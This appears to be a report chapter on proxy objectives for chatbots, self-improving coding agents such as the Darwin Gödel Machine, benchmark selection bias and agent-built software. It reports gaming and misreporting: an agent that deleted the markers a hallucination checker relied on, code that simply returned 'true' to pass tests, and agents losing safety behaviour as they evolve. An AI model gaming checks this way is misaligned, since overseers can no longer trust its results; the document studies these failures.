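People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to say goodbye. With the higher weight, it sometimes said it in every reply. Hearts are rare, at about one per 1,000 messages. Per million messages, the higher weight added about 280 hearts and 20,800 replies containing "bye".

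### Why ratings and needs separate

Hearts were a reasonable objective. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the chatbot, and that hearts and helpfulness generally rose together. But training harder for hearts made the model less helpful by their measure. The researchers attribute this to a limited training budget, since more effort on hearts leaves less for everything else.

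Training a chatbot on user ratings can make those ratings a worse guide to how helpful it is. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each point of help adds 1 to a chatbot's rating and each point of charm adds 2. Among chatbots that haven't been trained on ratings, the better ones may be both more helpful and more charming, so ratings are a fair guide to helpfulness. If training then adds ten points wherever they raise the rating most, all ten go to charm, and the rating rises by 20 while users get no more help than before.

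The same can happen with clicks, bookings or the number of people who return. Companies choose these objectives because software records them automatically, while what users need is often private, or slow or expensive to measure. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. Their company, Slingshot AI, makes Ash, a mental health chatbot. They couldn't measure changes in depression at the scale they needed, because questionnaires burden users and many people drop out, but they could easily record whether users came back.

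In simulated conversations, they predicted 39 user behaviours and chose the replies with the best weighted total:

$$V = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of behaviour $i$, such as agreeing, gaining an insight or returning within some days, and $w_i$ is the weight people gave it. Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95% of the full mixture's gain in predicted retention, but it also made users write shorter messages. Signs of distress fell as well, but Zhu and colleagues conclude that this was because users were telling the chatbot less. Rewarding long messages didn't work either, because it led users to ruminate.

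A balance of 26 signals avoided these failures in simulation, and in a test with real users, a model trained on a mixture of signals improved both retention and signs of therapeutic progress. These are the company's own results, but they suggest that usage data can be a reasonable objective if people combine the signals carefully. Another weighting had even higher predicted retention, and a system whose only objective was retention would have chosen it. Zhu and colleagues preferred the balanced weighting because the other one penalised users' long messages and made people disclose still less.

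## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that repairs a broken checkout page doesn't get better at repairing the next one. Since 2023, researchers have tried to build agents that improve, by letting them edit their own scaffolds and keeping the edits that raise a score. These experiments test recursive self-improvement more directly than any product does, because researchers can rerun the same system with self-editing switched off.

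*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an early version. It starts from an "improver", a short program that takes some code and a way of scoring it, consults a language model, and returns a better version of the code. An improver is itself code, so the system can apply it to itself:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

Here $I_{t-1}$ is the current improver, $L$ is the fixed language model, and $\hat{u}$ measures how much an improver improves other programs. If the current version typically raises a program's score by 5 points and a rewritten version raises it by 8, the rewrite is the better improver. The method assumes that an improver that is good at improving other programs will also be good at improving itself, and most later systems make some form of the same assumption.

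The improver found non-trivial improvements more often when it could read the scoring function's source code than when it had only an English description, probably because the code specifies exactly what earns points. Access to the code also makes any loophole in the scoring easier to find.

In the early 1980s, before language models, a program called EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb for solving problems. According to the survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues, its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Most newer systems instead use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to evaluate changes and discard the unproductive ones.

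### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. Their system begins with one simple coding agent and builds up an archive of its descendants:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement to the parent's design.
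3. The parent carries out the suggestion on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children go on to a total of 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it still works as a coding agent, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of picking agent $i$ as a parent is proportional to

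$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n_i$ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick it. This stops the search from spending all its effort on the current leader.

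Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems that users reported in Python projects on GitHub, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in six languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%, and the best Polyglot agent solved 30.7%, up from 14.2%. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

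The edits were sensible but unsurprising. The starting agent could change a file only by replacing all of it, and its descendants built an editor that replaces specific text. They also added a step that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best. Two ancestors of the agent that scored highest on SWE-bench scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

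### How much the self-editing added

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed. The Polyglot scores here come from the 50 tasks used in the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
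| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In one version of the experiment, the starting agent made every edit, so the process was not recursive. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents make the edits added another 11, so most of the gain came from ordinary search with an editor that never improved. The full system cost more than twice as much to run as the version with the fixed editor, which cost about $10,000, so some of the 11 points may reflect the extra spending.

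A better sign of recursion is the share of children that could still edit code. Over 80 rounds, this was 51.3% in the full system (about 41 children) and 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit (26 children). Improved agents broke their own code less often, which is a modest improvement in the ability to improve.

The benefits carried over to other models unevenly. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scaffold that evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting scaffold. It also doubled the starting score on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution. But the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini scored only slightly higher than the starting scaffold when run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.3% against 32.0%) or Claude 3.7 Sonnet (36.8% against 35.6%). Each of these gaps is about three of the 225 tasks, though Zhang, Hu and colleagues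 count the results as evidence that the improvements generalise.

### A perfect score for an unsolved problem

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave the system a different objective. When its input got very long, the language model sometimes wrote results for tests it had never run. To detect this, the scaffold attached markers to real tool use, and a checker searched the model's own text for them. A marker there meant the model was imitating a tool instead of using it.

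One agent scored 1.67 out of a possible 2 without tampering with the checker. Another scored the full 2 after only two edits by removing the markers the checker looked for, which its instructions forbade it to change. With no markers to find, the checker gave the agent a full score even though its model could still invent test results.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating happened more often when the code was visible. An agent still got past the checker without seeing it, because the evidence the checker relied on was part of the code the agent could edit. The hotel's booking software would have the same weakness if it could rewrite the code that counts completed bookings.

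In the main experiments, the model that suggested improvements could read the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task, so it could in principle have put the answers into an agent's code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues checked the edits by hand and found no sign of this.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores. Because high scorers don't always have good descendants, the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole family. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the rule. The system adds up the successes $n_s$ and failures $n_f$ of an agent and all its descendants, draws a random number from the distribution

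$$\text{Beta}\left(\kappa(1+n_s),\ \kappa(1+n_f)\right)$$

and edits the agent with the highest draw. The constant $\kappa$ sets how much the draws vary.

Suppose agent A solved 20 of 40 tasks and its descendants solved 30 of 120, while agent B solved 16 of 40 and its descendants solved 72 of 120. A has the better score, but B and its descendants together solved 88 of 160 tasks, compared with 50 of 160 for A's family, so the system will nearly always edit B. Randomness matters mainly for families with short records, because their draws vary more, which still gives them a chance of being chosen.

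*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent with an ordinary score can produce agents that score higher. In one Polyglot search, an agent solved 43 of 60 tasks, a typical score by then, and became a parent of 30 of the 36 agents that came after it. Several of its children solved all 60.

### Giving the editor better evidence

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each suggested edit is based on one agent's failure on one task. A useful technique discovered in one branch of the family tree never reaches the others. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) picks two parents at a time, preferring agents that score well and solve different tasks from their neighbours. Each parent can read the other's past edits, logs and failures before changing anything.

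Their best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced as many agents. On Polyglot, the figures were 88.3% and 68.3%. Both systems switched partway through from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison between them is therefore fair, but better scaffolds account for only part of the increase from 20.0% to 71.0%.

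Liu, Liu and colleagues let an agent examine two kinds of comparison as well as the usual single failure. It can compare its own attempts at two different tasks, or compare its failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task. For example, one task might need code search, editing and testing, and another might need code search, planning and retrying. A failure on one task could come from any of its three steps. If the agent fails both for the same reason, the fault must be in the search, the only step the tasks share.

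In a simplified model where each part of a scaffold is either right or wrong, such comparisons provably make a successful repair more likely. The proof assumes that the comparison is sound, for instance that the two failures share a cause, which is hard to ensure in practice. The benchmark result is better evidence. A small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, went from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot with no change to the model. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though some of that score must be due to the larger model.

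Yan, Hou and colleagues' method summarises how every agent produced so far performed on a task before suggesting an edit. They had noticed that the agents in one search together solved 15 percentage points more of the tasks than the best single agent. In one case, 10 of 17 attempts at a task ended with the agent submitting nothing. An edit based on a single failure added more instructions about checking the work, whereas comparing the attempts led to a simple check that a solution existed before the agent stopped.

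That method got better results than Group-Evolving Agents with fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write). It used 36% fewer on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot, because its agents finished their tasks in fewer steps. Summaries of each agent's attempt, without the overall pattern, helped much less.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite how it solves tasks, but it can't rewrite the step that suggests what to change. People wrote that step for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved it into the program that the agent can edit. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

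The change matters most outside programming. An agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing its own code, but one that gets better at writing poetry probably won't. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried two tasks of the second kind. In one, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot.

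In paper reviewing, the median score of five runs rose from 0% to 71.0%, compared with 63.0% for an agent designed by people. The 0% is misleading because the starting agent gave its answers in the wrong format, and part of the rise came from fixing that. When the researchers froze the meta agent, the median stayed at zero. The original Darwin Gödel Machine also stayed at zero until the researchers rewrote its suggestion step by hand for the new tasks, which raised its score to 59.0%. The difference between that score and the hyperagents' 71.0% was not statistically significant. Still, it is useful that self-editing did at least as well as tailoring by hand.

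In the robot task, the agents had practised only on designing rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to design a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The hyperagents' rewards almost always made the robot jump, while those from the hand-tailored system often only made it stand tall.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then directly tested the meta agents' ability to improve other agents. They froze meta agents from the finished runs and gave each 50 rounds to produce a better agent for a task it had never seen, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. They measured the gain from the starting agent to the best one produced. The untrained meta agent's median gain was zero, and agents from the hand-tailored Darwin Gödel Machine did little better. The evolved hyperagents achieved large gains, and in a further comparison, nearly all of the benefit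 came from the meta agent.

This is the kind of test needed to show recursion. The meta agents had added a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions performed, both of which would help with any job. But the starting agent for grading also failed because of its answer format, so part of what transferred may have been a tendency to fix formats. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

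### Improvement without a benchmark

All these systems spend most of their effort testing agents. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ELITE, a method without those tests. In each round, a language model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements. It builds each one separately from the same parent, reads all seven results, and writes one new version that combines the parts that fit together. Automatic checks confirm only that the new version runs, stays within the permitted files and can use its tools.

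They compared ELITE with their own reruns of the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two older systems evolved on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software jobs. ELITE attempted no tasks until it had finished. Each figure for an evolved agent is an average of three runs:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
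| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The older systems gained 27 and 28 points on the tasks they had practised on and practically nothing elsewhere, which suggests that much of their gain came from fitting the test. ELITE gained almost as much on SWE-bench Pro without practising on it, so a gain of that size is possible without such fitting.

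The contrast is less sharp with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. In single runs, both older systems gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 8 on Polyglot. Ren, Rong and colleagues also have a stake in ELITE's success, though several of them helped design the Huxley-Gödel Machine and had no obvious reason to make it look bad. The original Darwin Gödel Machine did transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot, perhaps because its weaker model needed basic tools that help with any task, and newer models need them less.

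Results from a variant of ELITE support the same conclusion. Ren, Rong and colleagues tested the seven versions on 30 tasks and kept the highest scorer. The result on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7%, but the other two scores fell to 70.0% and 62.0%.

Without its basic checks, ELITE produced final agents that did no better on SWE-bench Pro than the starting agent and much worse on the other two benchmarks. A run with the checks took about 5 hours and cost $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

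### How picking the best inflates the score

A system that produces 80 agents and reports the best score will look successful even if none of them has improved. Suppose that all 80 are equally good, and that each has an even chance of solving any task in a test of 200. Their scores will average 50%, but luck will spread them around that figure with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

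The highest of 80 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring agent will therefore score about 58.6%, some 8.6 points too high. On 200 new tasks, its score will fall to about 50%.

The error depends on how many agents compete and how many tasks each attempts. For agents that truly solve half of all tasks, the best score is too high by about this many points:

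| Agents | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| 80 | 17 | 9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 11 | 7 |

Luck can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's main result on SWE-bench, where its best agent scored 50%. If 80 agents had all stayed at a true success rate of 20%, the best would have scored about 27% on 200 tasks. But luck could easily explain the 23.0% scored by the version that kept only its latest agent. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to choose it and 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark, even though it included those 50 tasks.

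Yan, Hou and colleagues measured how much their winning agents' scores dropped on retesting. They ran their own method and Group-Evolving Agents on 60 SWE-bench tasks, took the best of about 20 agents from each, and had it repeat the same tasks five times. The best agent from their own method dropped from 75.0% to an average of 70.3%, and the best from Group-Evolving Agents dropped from 71.7% to 66.3%. The typical agents in the two searches had scored 68.3% and 65.0%, so the retested winners were only 2.0 and 1.3 percentage points better.

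Both were still much better than the starting agent, which averaged 56.7% in the same repeated tests. The formula predicts a drop of about 11 points for 20 equally good agents and 60 tasks. The actual drops were half that, probably because all the agents solve certain tasks and none solve certain others, so luck affects the scores less. On Polyglot, one winner fell from 100% to 96% and the other didn't fall at all.

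Repeating the same tasks removes the luck of a single attempt, but an agent may also have adapted to those particular tasks. Zhou and colleagues warn that researchers may use related tasks to devise a change, choose between candidates and report the result, which makes familiarity with the test look like general progress. Testing on new tasks can show whether this has happened. On 140 SWE-bench tasks not used in the search, the starting agent solved 50.0%, Group-Evolving Agents 70.0%, and the method of Yan, Hou and colleagues 72.9%.

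This independently confirms that such systems produce better agents. However, most of those 140 tasks come from Django, a web framework that also supplied more than half of the search tasks. On 60 tasks from 12 projects, the gain from Group-Evolving Agents shrank from 20 points to 12. This result and the reruns by Ren, Rong and colleagues suggest that the improvements shrink as the work becomes less like the practice tasks.

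### Losing safety behaviour

An agent's score can also rise while something the benchmark doesn't measure gets worse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examines agents that lose some of their safety behaviour as they learn from their own experience, which it calls misevolution. According to a later survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), the study found this damage in the model and in the agent's memory, tools and workflow. A model that trains on its own output may refuse fewer harmful requests. Unsafe habits may build up in an agent's memory and override its original limits.

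An agent's memory can be damaged without any change to its model or code. Suppose a hotel's agent accurately notes that guests thank it warmly whenever it changes a booking without asking who they are. After a few hundred such notes, the agent may stop checking identities, which would let a stranger cancel someone's wedding party.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* suggests three causes. Developers usually do safety training last, so its effects may be shallow and easily lost. Agents rely on unvetted information. Repeated rounds of learning may also strengthen an agent's tendency to pursue goals and please users until it neglects its limits. These are hypotheses, and the study calls for larger tests in realistic settings. It does not establish how common the problem is.

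Agents that rewrite their scaffolds change their tools and workflows, so keeping the model fixed is only a partial safeguard. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in an isolated environment with strict time limits and saw no harmful behaviour. But the system's main objective counted only solved coding tasks, so an agent that had become more willing to delete files without asking would not have scored lower for it.

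### What people kept fixed

In almost all of these experiments, the language model stayed the same while the agents learned to use it better. The model's own abilities therefore limit how much even the best scaffold can achieve. Agents that train new models could exceed that limit, but their costs are different, and so is the evidence about them.

Better scaffolds can still improve results with newer models. Ren, Rong and colleagues started ELITE from an established scaffold, mini-swe-agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The agent's score on the SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, and it gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot.

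It is hard to tell whether such gains grow or shrink from round to round. In one ELITE run with DeepSeek, the first successful update added 21.7 points and the next four added 5.0 in total, which looks like rapidly diminishing returns. With Claude Opus 5.5, the first update added less than 2 points and the next two added nearly 7. Neither series is enough to determine $r$, the ratio of each gain to the one before, because scores can't exceed 100% and must level off even if the agent keeps improving at the same rate. Measuring $r$ would require a supply of tasks that stays hard as the agents improve.

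People also supplied most of the judgement about how to search. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, they chose the benchmark, the formula for choosing parents, the number of rounds and the rule for entering the archive. The prompt that asked for improvements included advice from experience, such as avoiding loops that might never end and building tools that work in any project. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents in a preliminary trial, but kept it fixed in their main experiments.

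Each SWE-bench problem comes with a description of what is wrong, a working project to repair, and tests that determine whether the repair succeeded. Somebody had already built the software, used it, and found something to fix, so the tasks left the agents little to decide.

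## Case reports of agents building whole new programs

An agent that starts from an empty folder has far more to decide than one that repairs a SWE-bench project. It has to choose a structure, pick what to write first and judge whether the result is any good. In early 2026, Anthropic, Cursor, OpenAI and StrongDM each described agents that had built large programs from scratch. Most of the evidence comes from the people who ran the projects, though outsiders have examined Anthropic's compiler and Cursor's browser.

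### Anthropic's C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* gives the fullest account. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the programming language C. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor, along with large programs such as the database SQLite. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

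In this simple scaffold, each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder, did the work in its own copy of the code, merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the file. A script then started a fresh session. No agent was in charge, and most picked the next obvious problem.

Carlini didn't approve individual changes and put most of the effort into finding good test suites, watching for mistakes the agents kept making, and writing new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks. Because agents don't keep track of time and would spend hours running tests, Carlini also gave them an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests.

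Compiling Linux was harder than passing the test suites. When hundreds of separate tests fail, each agent can take a different one, but Linux is one giant job, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini got around this by having GCC, a long-established C compiler, compile most of Linux's files, chosen at random, while Claude's compiler handled the rest. If Linux then worked, Claude's compiler had handled its share correctly. If it didn't, the agent gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again. With one bad file among 64, halving the number of possible files each time would find it in six builds. This let agents fix different bugs in different files, but it depended on already having a working compiler to compare with, which a team writing the first compiler for a new language would not have.

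GCC also did part of the compiler's job. Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it hands that stage to GCC. The compiler's own assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into machine code and join the pieces together, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's versions in the demonstration. Carlini tried hard to get the agents past several of the compiler's limits, but only partly succeeded.

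harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* soon provided an independent test of the compiler on SQLite, which comes as a single self-contained file of standard C. According to the summary in mindaslab's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), SQLite compiled correctly but ran between 737 and 158,000 times slower than GCC's version. At those rates, an operation that normally takes a tenth of a second would take between about a minute and more than four hours. In the same test, the compiler could process every C file in Linux, but the compiled files wouldn't link, which fits Carlini's warning about the assembler and linker.

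In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran got a much better result with a small simulation program. Compiled with the Claude C Compiler, it gave the right output and ran 2.76 times slower than when compiled by GCC with optimisations on, but 12% faster than with them off. The compiled programs worked in both tests, but their speed varied enormously, perhaps because compiler test suites mostly check whether the output is right.

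In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the C compiler Clang, reviewed the source code and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, which is competent textbook work with nothing novel. Some design choices seemed intended to pass the tests, and Lattner doubted that the compiler would handle code outside them well.

Lattner and Carlini also differ on how independent the work was. Carlini calls it a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. Lattner thinks Claude had learned from the code of GCC and LLVM during training and in effect translated large parts of them into another language. Lattner, who learned from GCC in the same way, doesn't object to this. But the agents rebuilt a kind of program that people have understood for decades, which is only weak evidence that they could design a new kind.

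### Cursor's browser

In January 2026 Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, announced that agents running for a week without human intervention had built a web browser that "kind of works". His post drew over 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The browser, FastRender, began as a side project of the Cursor engineer Wilson Lin, who wanted to see how many agents could usefully work together and never meant it for public use.

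Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes several designs that failed. At first, agents with equal roles coordinated through a shared file. Twenty of them did about as much work as one to three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also avoided difficult tasks. In the final design, a planner divides the work and gives large areas to sub-planners. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the code, then sends a written report to the planner that assigned the task. At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, Lin told Willison (2026) in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, and the project collected nearly 30,000 saved changes.

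People could stop a run once it had started, but they couldn't steer it. Between runs, they rewrote the instructions. The agents' first simple browser had a structure that could never have grown into a full one, which Lin blames on the specification. When the instructions said only to implement the web's standards, agents went deep into obscure features. They also paid too little attention to speed until Lin demanded it and enforced time limits. The team put the official standards into the project's folder and gave the agents reference images to compare with their own screenshots. The claim of no human intervention is therefore accurate for the week but not for the project as a whole.

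The browser wasn't entirely new, either. The agents used an existing library to lay out parts of the page, and one of them added an existing JavaScript engine because other agents hadn't finished theirs. The engineer, posting on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, acknowledged that the browser's own engine had started as a copy of a personal project. In a later run, some libraries were banned by name.

When emsh.cat tried to compile the published code, the build failed with 34 errors. Lin fixed the build. In the demonstration for Willison, which had JavaScript switched off, the browser displayed GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN a little slowly but well enough to use.

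Letting agents submit changes with small errors probably contributed to the broken build. When every change had to be free of errors, a single typo could stop the whole system, because dozens of agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. Lin therefore allowed small errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. The number of errors stayed low and steady, but at any moment the program might not compile. Lin now suggests a clean-up pass before each release.

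A working browser can still be very hard to change. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the company sees. It estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a program that scored 4. The company sells the tool that produced these scores, which measure how the code is organised, not how well the browser works. But the result matters for self-building software, because it has to keep changing what it has built.

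Agents could avoid that problem by writing a new version from scratch each time. Software Improvement Group considers this too expensive, since it roughly estimates that the original experiment cost several million dollars, based on an assumed 10 to 20 trillion tokens.

*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a programmer who was so annoyed by the publicity around FastRender that they built a browser with a single agent. It took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 1.6 million for FastRender, and it displays pages using no outside libraries except the operating system's. FastRender attempts much more, but the number of agents or lines of code is a poor measure of a program's quality, and having one person steer may greatly reduce the computing needed.

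### OpenAI's product without hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that hundreds of OpenAI's employees have used, unlike the compiler and the browser, which were experiments. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote all of its code, about a million lines in some 1,500 pull requests, over five months. Three engineers, later seven, directed the agent. Lopopolo estimates that this took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, but doesn't name the product or give its cost or defect rate.

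These figures average about 670 lines per pull request. Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, or more than 2,300 lines, which is a lot to read carefully on top of other work. The team doesn't require people to read them. Agents review each other's changes and often merge their own.

The engineers' job was to make this possible. Progress was slow at first, mainly because the agents lacked tools and clear structure. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and had Codex build it. They also set rules for which parts of the program could depend on which others, and automatic checks enforced those rules. Codex can now start its own copy of the product, reproduce a bug, record a video of it, write a fix and record a second video showing that the fix worked.

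Codex also reads error logs and response times, but these come from the temporary copies it runs for itself. People set the priorities and turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria, the conditions a change has to meet. Agents have taken over building and much of the checking in the improvement loop, but people still interpret users' experience.

The code also tended to get worse over time, because Codex copies whatever patterns it finds, including bad ones. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. Then they wrote their standards down as rules and had agents regularly look for violations and fix them. A person can review most of those fixes in under a minute. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether a program written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

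### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM's three-person AI team, which forbids people to write or review code, had to find another way to tell whether its software worked. Early on, McCarthy reports, an agent passed narrow tests by writing code that simply returned "true". An agent can also rewrite any test stored with the code. The team therefore keeps its scenarios, which follow a user through a whole job, where the agents writing the code can't see them. A language model judges the results, and the team tracks a number it calls satisfaction:

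$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{\text{runs that would probably satisfy the user}}{\text{all runs}}$$

This suits software that behaves a little differently each time, but an average can hide a serious fault. StrongDM's software manages who can access each of a company's services. If 970 of 1,000 runs went well but a dismissed employee kept access to confidential files in the other 30, a satisfaction score of 97% would not reassure the customer. The formula counts all failures equally, so somebody has to decide which ones matter most.

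The software has to work with services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs, which limit how often a program may contact them. The team had agents build imitations of six services so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, explains that the agents worked from the services' public documentation. The published software libraries that programs normally use to contact these services provided a good check, because an imitation is probably faithful if the same library works with it unchanged.

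Willison saw working demonstrations three months after the team formed. The team has since released a program of about 32,000 lines that stores agents' conversations. It has also released a coding agent that consists only of three text files of specifications, and users are meant to have their own agents write the code from these. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models. Willison finds the approach much less interesting at that price, about $20,000 a month. Neither reports how many faults reached customers, which readers would most want to know about security software whose code nobody has read.

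### Rebuilt games and office software

A finished program is a very detailed specification. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (October 2026) reports that hobbyists were using AI to recover the source code of commercial games from the finished products, work that used to take groups of volunteers years. One of the hobby's main sites, decomp.dev, announced on 15 October that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

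TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that decompiling games suits agents because software can check the result against the original. In the strictest version of the hobby, the recovered source code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the game. An agent can therefore try thousands of variations and check immediately whether each one is right, without human judgment.

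404 Media also describes clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products that mostly work, though the clones' legal position is unclear. A clone's code differs from the original's, so its maker can compare the two programs only by what they do. The maker still benefits from decades of decisions about what a word processor should do, many of which followed complaints from users. An agent can copy the results of those decisions, such as the position of a button, without knowing the reasons for them.

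### What people had already made

| Project | Available beforehand | Supplied by people during the work |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | test suites, GCC, programs to compile | new tests and checks |
| Browser | web standards | revised instructions, a redesigned scaffold |
| OpenAI's product | a few templates | priorities, acceptance criteria, coding rules |
| StrongDM's software | other companies' services and their documentation | specifications and scenarios |
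| Rebuilt games | the finished game | the choice of game |

Agents needed the least help where the best standard already existed. OpenAI's product had no original to match and no ready-made test suite, and its engineers kept making decisions for five months. Agents could therefore succeed without an existing standard, but people had to keep supplying one. This is a problem for the argument that software could design new systems alone, because a really new system is the least likely to have an existing standard.

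No system in these projects detected from people's behaviour that they needed a new program, then built and released it unaided. A person chose what to build every time. Amplitude's week-long trial came closest, with an agent that picked new features for itself, but an engineer had started the app and the loop. Somebody may have built such a system without publishing it. The parts already exist, as Amplitude's Wave writes specifications from usage data and StrongDM's agents write programs from specifications. Connecting the two looks fairly easy. Finding out whether anyone wanted the resulting program would be much harder and would need a checker that none of these projects had.

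### How often it works

One working compiler shows that agents can build a compiler, but not how often they would succeed, because companies choose which projects to write about. A company that published its one success out of ten attempts would leave the same impression as a company that succeeded on its only attempt. Carlini is unusually open about this and reports how earlier models did on the same task. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

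A benchmark gives a success rate because it fixes the tasks in advance and counts the failures. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) used 200 existing programs, from small command-line tools to SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. An agent received each finished program and its instructions, but had no source code or internet access. It could run the program any number of times to observe its behaviour, and then had to write its own version in any language. Hidden tests, typically 770 per program, compared the new version's behaviour with the original's.

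None of the nine models tested in May 2026 fully reproduced any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for six of the 200 programs (3%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent seven times as much per program and reached that level on only 1.6%. All the models did better on small tools than on large systems such as FFmpeg, and they tended to put everything into one large file, which human programmers rarely do.

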